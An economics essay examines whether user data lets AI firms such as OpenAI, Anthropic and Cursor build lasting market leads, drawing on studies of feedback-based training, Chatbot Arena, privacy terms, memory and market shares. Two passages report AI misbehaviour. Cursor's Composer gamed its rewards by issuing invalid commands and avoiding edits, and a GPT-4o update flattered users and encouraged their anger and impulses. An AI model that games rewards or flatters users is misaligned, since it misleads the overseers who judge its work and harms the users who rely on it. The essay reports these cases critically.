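*Monetary Policy and Business Cycles in the Data Economy* (Groh, Pfäuti and Saidi, 2024) uses booms to look for a data feedback loop, because a boom brings customers to firms for reasons that have little to do with any one firm's product. In the paper's model, a general rise in productivity helps data-rich firms proportionally less because they are already productive. They should therefore lose market share in a boom if there is no loop, but gain it if the loop is strong, because the extra sales also improve their data.

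Groh and colleagues measured how much American listed firms relied on data by using LinkedIn profiles to find the share of each firm's staff who were data analysts, data scientists, data engineers or database administrators. Firms with at least one such worker lost market share in booms compared with firms that had none. Among firms with data workers, those with a higher share of them gained. The researchers conclude that the feedback loop is fairly strong among firms that use data and absent among firms that don't.

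The second effect is very small. The study estimates that if a firm's share of data workers is one standard deviation (about three percentage points) higher, a typical boom adds roughly 0.03 percentage points to its market share. Firms with data workers had an average market share of 4.9%, compared with 1.1% for the others, but this gap doesn't show that data made them large, because a big company is far more likely to employ at least one data analyst. The conclusion about the loop also depends on the model being right, since the researchers observed neither the data nor any improvement in products. Firms with many analysts might instead gain share in booms because they are better at using data they bought to spot where demand is growing.

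### Measuring data itself

Records from a cloud-computing provider, which rents storage and processing power to other companies, come closer to measuring data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, uses such records to study the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. EU firms cut their data storage by 26% and their processing by 15% relative to similar American firms.

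The researchers estimate that the law had the same effect as a 22% rise in the cost of data, but raised firms' total production costs by only 0.1–0.6%. This implies that data accounts for roughly 0.5–3% of costs. Losing a substantial amount of data therefore seems to have done little damage to the average firm in the study, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that data largely determines how big firms become. But firms probably deleted their least useful records first. The estimate also covers only production costs, so it could miss customers who left because a product got worse. And stored data includes payrolls, backups and much else that contains no information about customers.

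In the model in *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?* (Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, 2026), a firm without enough AI capability can become worse off by collecting more raw data, because it can't sort the useful part from the rest. Better AI therefore helps data-rich firms most. But access to data that someone else has already processed lets firms with little computing power compete. The search suggestions that the Chinese app bought from the market leader were data of this kind.

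They report that company data from 2000 to 2023 confirm both predictions. To separate cause from effect, they use two events outside individual firms' control: the 2006 launch of Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, and the 2017 arrival of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

None of these studies tests whether small data-savvy firms overtake large ones. A test would need to measure how much data each firm collects per sale and follow firms from their earliest, loss-making years, including those that ran out of money. Babina and colleagues' main comparison leaves such firms out because it covers only companies that were already listed in 2010 and still had sales in 2018. Many of the Chinese firms are young, but they got their extra data from the police, not by collecting more from each customer.

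## Whether users' data improves language models

Company statistics can show that a data-rich firm grew, but they rarely show how the data affected its product. Some developers of language models have published which signals they collected from users and how much the model improved afterwards. User data has clearly improved tools that complete programmers' code. The gains in general conversation are smaller, and much of the improvement does not depend on users' comments. In one well-known case, users' ratings probably helped make a model worse.

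### Where users' data can enter

Users' data has contributed little to pre-training, in which a company trains a model on a huge body of text. Companies trained the first generation of chatbots on web pages, books and public code, and had few users at the time to collect data from.

Users have more influence in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. User data is one input among several, since the signals cover whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful as well as whether users like it.

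Users also influence which version of a model a company releases. OpenAI gives a promising candidate to a small number of people and looks at their ratings, their choices between two answers and how they use the model. A company with more users can detect smaller improvements. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² observations of each version to detect a change of d in a rate of p. If users accept 30% of suggestions, detecting a rise to 30.6% takes about 93,000 suggestions per version, and detecting a rise half as large takes four times as many. A firm with a few million requests a day could finish the first experiment within a day, so this advantage disappears once firms reach a fairly modest size.

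These routes all involve across-user learning, because they change the model that everyone uses. An assistant can also store notes about one customer and use them in later conversations. This is within-user learning, and it does not change the model.

### Why users' reactions are hard to read

Most people don't tell a chatbot what they thought of its answer. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations gathered by offering free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for the logs. About 82% of the messages expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% criticised it and 1% praised it.

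Even counting the feedback is difficult. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted messages from the same collection and found that about 36% of follow-ups were second attempts with some feedback, roughly twice the share of criticism that Peng and colleagues found. Jin and colleagues included people who merely clarified their request, and it is hard to tell whether they were unhappy with the answer or had asked the wrong question.

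Praise can also be misleading. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, because users tended to praise a model for going along with an inappropriate request. Complaints can mislead too, since people object when a model correctly refuses to help with something dangerous. Peng and colleagues found 572 such complaints among about 186,000 training examples and corrected them. Without that correction, their smaller model's accuracy at recognising a proper refusal fell from 90% to 29%.

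Companies can also track what users do with answers. Copying an answer probably means the user found it useful, but users may also be satisfied with answers they don't copy. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies this lack of clear negative examples as one of two main problems with such signals. The other is selection bias, because the people who react may differ from those who don't.

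Code gives a clearer signal because a programmer has to make it work. If a programmer rewrites a line that an assistant suggested, the final version shows what the assistant should have written, though not always, since programmers in a hurry leave quick fixes behind.

### Code completion

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature predicts and suggests the programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the company trains Tab on users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions.

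In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model that maximises its reward therefore makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. It learns from users' choices both what to suggest and when to suggest nothing.

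The model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement was almost entirely that they had fewer to reject. That makes the product less annoying, which may well win customers, but readers could easily take the 28% figure to mean that the model had become much better at writing code.

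Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has published a fuller account of a similar product. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used records from about 10,000 developers at Tencent Cloud, who each sent an average of 273 completion requests a day. For each request, the researchers recorded the code just before and after the gap the assistant was trying to fill. They waited until the developer had finished working there, then took whatever code was in the gap as the right answer. Another language model cut this down to the part that would have been useful at the time and filtered out mistakes, passwords and personal information.

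The researchers trained a small model on 50,000 of these examples and improved their method over five months. The starting point was a model trained on ordinary human-written data. They also gave the new model to users outside the company:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent developers: suggestions accepted | 25.7% | 35.7% |
| Tencent developers: share of code written by AI | 35.2% | 38.3% |
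| Outside users: suggestions accepted | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| Outside users: share of code written by AI | 36.1% | 40.6% |

Acceptance again rose much more than the amount of code the tool contributed. Tencent's training also included examples in which the right response was to suggest nothing. The results for outside users are the better evidence of across-user learning, because they show that data from one company's programmers helped people elsewhere. The gain for Tencent's own developers built up while the team was changing how it extracted, filtered and mixed the data, so some of that gain came from better engineering.

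Dong and colleagues tested between 30,000 and 200,000 Python examples and found that quality did not plateau. They measured quality by how closely the output matched a reference answer, not by how often programmers accepted it. They conclude that a widely used product creates a "strategic moat". But 50,000 examples is under 2% of the requests Tencent received in one day. If only one request in a hundred survives filtering, a rival with 1,000 equally active developers would collect that many examples in about 18 days. If quality keeps rising well beyond 200,000 examples, a large firm will stay ahead, but a newcomer can get the gains measured so far with very few customers.

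### An agent retrained every five hours

Cursor applies a similar method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete a whole task. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from people using the current version, turns their responses into rewards, adjusts the model, checks that it has not got worse on standard tests and releases it.

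In comparisons between groups of users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest for so much data. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and training needs large batches to make progress, which gives a firm with heavy traffic an advantage that a small firm can't easily copy.

But the advantage depends on current traffic rather than accumulated records. Cursor wants the data for each update to come from the version it is updating, because reactions to an older model are a less reliable guide to improving the current one. A rival that overtook Cursor in daily use would soon have more useful data for this method, however long Cursor had been collecting it. In the terms of Farboodi and Veldkamp's model of the data economy, this kind of data depreciates very fast.

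Models also learn ways to score well without helping users. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid a bad score. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions before risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, it would have edited less and less. Cursor had to notice both problems and change the rewards, so a firm needs skill as well as data to make this loop work.

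### What Chatbot Arena data is worth

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. AI companies use its rankings to advertise their models, and they also receive some of the data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The website showed some firms' models more often and removed others sooner. Firms that ran their own models could also record every prompt the site sent them, while others often had to request a 20% sample.

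To measure the effect of the data, the researchers trained three copies of one small model, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on difficult questions that Arena visitors had asked. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins against Llama on Arena questions | MMLU score |
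|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Access to Arena data more than doubled the win rate, with sharply diminishing returns. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 30% added 19 percentage points to the win rate, and raising it from 30% to 70% added 7. General knowledge did not improve.

Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the model learned little beyond the habits of one website's visitors. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month, so training on one month's prompts helps a model answer the next month's. Such overfitting is bad for a leaderboard that is supposed to measure general ability, but it would be an advantage for a company training on its own customers' questions, because those customers are the people it wants to serve.

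The data also contains answers from competing models, so part of the gain may have come from imitating them. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a smaller AI company that competes on the leaderboard and has an interest in fairer access. The experiment is still well controlled, because the models differed only in their training data.

### Training on real conversations

Newer methods try to learn from what people say to a chatbot, without asking for ratings. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) give a model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word in its earlier answer. Suppose someone asked for a plain yes or no and then complained about getting a full sentence. Once the model sees the complaint, the extra words become less likely, and training carries this change over to future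 answers to similar requests.

The researchers applied this to Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, using 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had picked because they contained feedback. They repeated the training with 14,000 conversations chosen at random:

| Test | Before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
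| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The selected conversations helped on every test, though most of the gains were small. Randomly chosen conversations helped less and slightly lowered maths and coding scores. The selected set is only about 3% of WildChat, so a company would need to collect more than thirty conversations to find one as useful.

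Filtering the data mattered even more in a study by Jin and colleagues, most of whom were at Meta. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite answers that had disappointed WildChat users, guided by the users' comments, and trained it to prefer the new versions. Its score on a test built from real users' conversations rose by 23.4 points when another model filtered out poor examples before training, but by only 2.5 points without the filter.

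They also had the model rewrite the same kind of disappointing answers from scratch, without seeing the users' comments. This comparison helps to separate the value of the comments from everything else in the process. The first column of scores below is the percentage of replies to real users that an AI judge preferred to ChatGPT's original.

| Training | Real users' conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
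|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without users' comments | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by users' comments | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

On real conversations, users' comments added 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained. On the two standard tests, they added about one point or less. Most of the improvement came from giving the model another try at answering real requests, which a firm can do without any feedback if it has the requests. Users' comments seem most valuable for learning what particular people want.

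The number of users also matters, apart from the amount of data. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users with a few conversations each than from 10 users who supplied the same amount of data. Peng and colleagues found the same with datasets of equal size, one of which came from ten times as many people. This supports the idea that more customers make better data, but 1,268 users is very few for a commercial product, and neither experiment shows whether data from a hundred million users improves a model more than data from one million.

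### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model too agreeable. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the ratings probably made the flattery worse because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. This is the company's early assessment, and it did not publish a test that removed only the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the ratings contributed.

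User data also misled OpenAI when it was deciding whether to release the update. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users and released it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A data feedback loop improves a product only if customers respond better to better versions of it. In this case, users' immediate reactions improved as the product got worse, so a firm that followed those reactions more efficiently would have made its product worse faster. OpenAI now says it will block a release based on expert judgement even when the user data look good. Its large user base still helped, because early use and feedback revealed the problem within two days of the full release.

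### What companies can use instead

A firm without many customers can pay people to write example answers or to judge pairs of answers. Peng and colleagues offer one of the most direct comparisons of this paid data with user data. They trained a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores, entirely on feedback in WildChat, and tested it against models trained mainly on annotators' comparisons. It beat them on one test of resistance to superficial features such as length, scoring 69.7% against 62.8% for the best of the others, but trailed on another, with 86.0% against 95.1%. The free feedback was therefore roughly as good as the paid kind, so having users saves a firm money on annotators, but a firm without them can buy a substitute.

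Training on a stronger model's answers may work better than either. Liu and colleagues took requests from WildChat and had GPT-4o mini write new answers, which they used to train two older models. For one of these, Mistral 7B, the scores were:

| Training examples | Easier test (MT-Bench) | Harder test (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 5.96 | 56.2 |
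| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that took the complaints into account | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the easier test but made them much worse on the harder one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder test contains detailed, clear requests, and that a model trained to guess what people really meant may follow such requests less closely. A firm with some prompts and access to a better model could have gotten nearly all the benefit on the harder test without any feedback from its own users. But that better model was much stronger than the models it taught, so the result is little evidence about how a company that already has a leading model should improve.

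A company can also simulate users. For their reasoning tests, Jin and colleagues took 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems, in which annotators had already marked the mistakes, and generated simulated user messages pointing out those mistakes. Training on this data raised the model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Jin and colleagues present this as evidence for learning from interaction, but every correction came from paid annotators rather than real users.

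Automatically graded tasks need even less human help, because a program can check whether code runs or a sum is right. For example, a developer can remove a feature from a working application, ask the model to restore it, and run the application's own tests on the result. Cursor, which has one of the most developed user-data loops in the industry, relies heavily on such tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Cursor* that Composer 2.5 started from the same freely available model as Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. For an earlier version, Cursor increased reinforcement learning 20-fold without changing the pre-trained model and saw steady gains on its own coding test.

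Cursor uses live data mainly because it can't simulate the person giving the instructions well. A program can test whether code works, but not whether the agent changed more than the user wanted or should have asked first. How much user data improves a language model probably depends on how easily a machine can check the answers. It adds little in mathematics, where checking is easy, and more in questions of style, tone and judgement. People's reactions are also hardest to interpret in those areas, as the GPT-4o update showed.

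All of these controlled comparisons used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Better models make fewer of the simple mistakes that users in WildChat complained about, so ordinary feedback may become less valuable as models improve. But people now give models longer and more varied work, and a company may learn more from the outcome of a long task than from a comment on a single answer.

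### Whose data a company may use

A company's contracts and privacy settings determine how much of this data it can train on, and the rules for consumers and businesses are very different. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's terms let it train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they switched this off. Anthropic had just moved to a similar arrangement after years of leaving consumers' chats out of training by default. It asked consumers to choose, with the option to allow training already selected. Google could use conversations with its Gemini app if the user's activity setting was on. Meta trained on people's conversations with its assistant and on their public posts.

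Business customers had stronger protection. OpenAI and Anthropic did not train on data from their business products unless the customer agreed, and Google made a similar promise to organisations that used its office software. In most cases, Google's terms for software developers let it learn from prompts sent through the free version of its service but not through the paid one. This resembles the barter in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, in which customers give up data as well as money for what they buy.

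As a result, the customers who bring in the most revenue may contribute the least data. A lawyer who corrects a draft contract, or an engineer who repairs a model's code, gives a much clearer signal than someone who types "thanks", and much of that work is done under business terms. Tencent avoided this problem by learning from developers inside its own company. AI firms can do the same with their own engineers, although the data then covers a narrower range of people and tasks.

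Business terms can still allow within-user learning. A supplier that is not allowed to use a bank's documents to improve the model for everyone can let the bank's own assistant refer to them. Cursor is exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations.

### Assistants that remember

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini used to treat each conversation as new, but they now recall earlier ones. In *The Memory Wars*, Mario Brcic argues that an assistant's value grows faster than the amount it remembers, because it can connect its memories. He offers no measurements, but suggests that researchers test this by timing how long a new assistant takes to become as useful as the one it replaces.

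The experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues come close to such a test for a user's preferred style. They simulated a user who preferred short, casual answers suited to beginners, and let a small model adjust itself after each exchange. A judge preferred its answers to the original model's over 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and over 95% of the time after 200. When the simulated user's preferences suddenly reversed, the model soon adapted. If real people are as easy to learn from, a rival assistant could learn someone's preferred style as well as their current assistant has within a few weeks of normal use. But the simulated users had simple, consistent preferences, and a language model both simulated them and judged the answers.

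Many users may not need an assistant to adapt much to them. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 84.5% wanted a serious and professional tone and 77.1% wanted clearly structured answers. A new assistant could satisfy most of them with its default settings. Preferences on length were more divided, with 49.9% wanting full answers and 36.0% wanting short ones, but a user can state that preference in a sentence.

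Facts about a customer are harder to replace. An assistant that has helped someone run a small business for two years may have information on its suppliers, its unfinished plans and the reasons for past decisions. The customer would have to explain all this to a new assistant, and may not remember it all. This is the switching cost in Hagiu and Wright's model of learning about one customer, and it should grow as people give assistants longer projects.

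Whether users can move an assistant's memories of them to another assistant depends partly on how the company stores them. Some are stored as plain text, which is easy to move. In October 2025, Anthropic began letting people copy memories from a rival assistant into Claude and export them again. Experiments suggest that a text summary can preserve much of what an assistant has learned about a user. In Jin and colleagues' work, giving the trained model a short written description of the user raised its personalisation score from 54.6 to 62.5, although it followed instructions slightly less well. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' test, a model that read a full description of the person's tastes did nearly as well as one that had learned them through conversation.

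Brcic wants governments to require companies to let users move their whole memory, and thinks they could do this within a year. This rule would work well for notes and past conversations. It would be harder to apply if companies adjusted a separate copy of the model to each customer, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did, because what the model learned would be spread across millions of numbers that a different model couldn't use. The customer could take the conversations, but the new company would have to train its own model on them.

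## Market shares in AI since ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it became the first company with a mass audience for a chatbot. If user data gave a lasting advantage, OpenAI should have kept its lead. It still has far more consumers than any other AI company, but Anthropic passed it among American businesses in 2026, and rivals had matched its best models long before that.

### Consumers

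The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024 and more than 800 million in December 2025, according to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). In June 2026, it had over a billion monthly users, according to Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). Monthly counts are higher than weekly ones because they include more occasional users.

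ChatGPT's market share has fallen even as its audience has grown. Similarweb, which measures web traffic, estimates that ChatGPT received about 87% of visits to chatbot websites in January 2025 and about 65% a year later. Google's Gemini rose from about 6% to more than 21% over the same year. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July 2026 Similarweb report on a market that is growing rapidly and fragmenting.

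Hale put ChatGPT's market share below 50% in June 2026. The marketing firm Graphite, however, estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of all website and app sessions on six chatbots that September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

Both can be right, because a share of sessions depends on how often people open each product. The research firm EMARKETER expects 30% of American internet users to use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, 21.8% to use Gemini and 5.4% to use Anthropic's Claude (*Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*). If people are counted once for each product they use, ChatGPT has about 52% of the three products' users. To account for 81% of sessions, the average ChatGPT user would have to open it nearly four times as often as the average user of a rival opens theirs. This comparison is rough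 because the estimates don't cover exactly the same people or products, but OpenAI probably has a larger lead in consumer data than in number of consumers.

### Businesses

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for American companies, tracks the share of its customers that pay each AI company. Its index covers more than 85,000 businesses and counts a business if it made any payment for AI during the month, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out that the index doesn't measure how much each business spends.

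The table combines figures from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian (2026):

| Month | Paid OpenAI | Paid Anthropic | Paid any AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | – | about 4% | – |
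| March 2025 | – | 7% | – |
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% | 44.8% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% | 46.8% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% | 50.6% |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% | 56.8% |

Anthropic's customers grew from one business in 25 to almost one in two in under two years. OpenAI recovered after April, so it lost first place but kept its customers.

The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates how much companies spend on API access, which lets their own software send requests to a model. The figures for 2023 come from its report of a year earlier, and the rest from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). The last column repeats EMARKETER's forecast for consumers:

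| | API spending, 2023 | API spending, 2025 | API spending, 2026 | US internet users each week, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 31% | 30% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 9% | 21.8% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% | 5.4% |

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but company revenues support Menlo's ranking. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $4 billion in July 2025 and passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), an analysis of the company's filing for its stock market listing, reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI took in about $10 billion that quarter, more than half of it from businesses (Rike and Buchanan, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, 2026). Anthropic therefore earned about two thirds more than OpenAI, although it had less than a fifth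 of ChatGPT's weekly American users.

### Coding tools

Menlo Ventures estimates that companies spent $34 billion on AI coding tools in 2026. Spending on the AI labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while spending on all other coding tools grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. The labs' share therefore rose from a little under a quarter to about 70%.

Independent tools such as Cursor were recording programmers' reactions before the labs' agents existed. These records may have helped the tools grow but did not protect their market share. The labs had the strongest models and could sell them directly to programmers, so a better model seems to have mattered more than a longer record of what users accepted or rejected.

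### More users, but not a better model

Across-user learning should give the company with the most users the best model, or at least a growing advantage in quality. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracks which model had the highest score on an index of eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for about a year. From around April 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and then Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro briefly took the lead, and the lead has changed more often since then.

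Anthropic had a leading model before it had many customers. It had 12% of API spending in 2023, and only about 4% of Ramp's businesses were paying it in January 2025. This order suggests that the better model brought the customers, which supports the third link in the loop. User data can't easily explain Anthropic's early quality, because OpenAI had much more of it.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were still level in November 2026, when ChatGPT had more than five times as many weekly users in the United States as Claude. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on a scale that combines many benchmarks, five points above the previous best, from OpenAI. A week later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

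This comparison may understate the value of user data. Benchmarks mostly contain questions whose answers a machine can check, and user data seems to matter least for these. ChatGPT might be better at judging what an ordinary person wants from a vague request, but this would barely affect its score on Epoch's index. Epoch AI also graded the two models by hand on tasks from its own staff's work, where judgement matters more. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. But these tasks came from a research group, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models handle the cooking questions and personal problems that people bring to ChatGPT.

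Consumer numbers are also a poor guide to how much useful data each company has. Many of Anthropic's customers are programmers, but about 80% of its business comes from enterprise clients, according to EMARKETER, and it trains on those clients' data only if they agree.

Gemini gained consumers quickly between 2025 and 2026, while Google's share of API spending fell from 21% to 9%. If the extra consumers had made Gemini much better for businesses, that share should not have fallen so far.

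### Adding a second supplier

Market shares can change quickly even when few customers switch. OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets software developers use hundreds of models through one connection, so switching models takes very little work. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied how OpenRouter customers responded to three new models in early 2025. Use of each model jumped immediately and stabilized within a few weeks.

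Most of the new use did not come from rival companies. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model, grew without any visible loss to its competitors. In MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a 2026 workshop, economists draw the same conclusion about later models.

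Market shares can be unstable even when customers are loyal, because the market is growing quickly. Use of OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 to more than 250 billion in April. A company with half of the market in January could have kept all of its existing business, won none of the new business, and had about a tenth of the market in April.

Demirer and colleagues, who extended this work to December 2025, found that leading models usually kept first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of all use, and none of them had existed in February. Among companies, Anthropic had half of all use in early 2025, Google passed it with just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both after August.

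xAI is a good example of how little a lead in one use may protect a company. Programmers on OpenRouter had preferred Claude through four successive versions. Then xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast coding model, and it became the most popular one for programming within weeks. In Hagiu and Wright's model of price competition, too, an entrant gets past an incumbent's data by charging less.

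Price and test scores do not fully explain market shares. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Programmers still used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may be better in ways that tests do not measure, that programmers may trust the brand, or that their tools may work better with it. Any of these could make a lead last even without an advantage from user data.

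OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and they chose a service designed for switching between models. Demirer and colleagues therefore also studied firms that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The share of these firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of the firms using several models still did more than 90% of their work on one, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the firms were experimenting.

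This is multihoming across models, not necessarily across companies. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm that used two of them usually had one supplier. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to other companies' models.

Ramp's payment data show multihoming across companies more directly. In January 2026, about 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. About 16% of all businesses paid both, twice the share a year earlier. Ramp thought businesses might keep several suppliers for different teams, or might try both and then settle on one.

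By October 2026, many businesses had not settled on a single AI company. That month, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, which adds up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% paid any AI company. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is nearly two thirds of Anthropic's customers.

Ramp found that OpenAI and Anthropic each lost about 4% of their business customers every month, which would add up to 39% over a year if the rate stayed the same. Because the two rates were equal, Ramp concluded that Anthropic's growth came mainly from OpenAI customers who added Anthropic as a second supplier.

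Multihoming, or using several suppliers at once, weakens a data feedback loop because a customer who joins the leader still provides data to its rival. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, in which markets tip toward one firm, leaves this out by assuming that each consumer uses only one product at a time. Multihoming doesn't eliminate the loop, because a supplier that gets only a tenth of a firm's requests learns less from them than the firm's main supplier does.

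### How rivals catch up

A company with few users can learn from a leader with many through distillation, which means training on the answers of the leader's model. Anything the leader has learned from its users that affects those answers can pass to the follower. The leader's knowledge of individual customers does not pass on, because it is not part of the model.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

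People disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that an American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, and Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. If the American official is right, the gap should widen once American companies get better at blocking the accounts that collect their models' answers. Distillation cannot easily explain how Anthropic, Google and xAI each took first place from OpenAI, since a company that copies the leader's answers has trouble overtaking the leader.

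The Chinese companies publish many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models in early December 2026. The gap depends on the task. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

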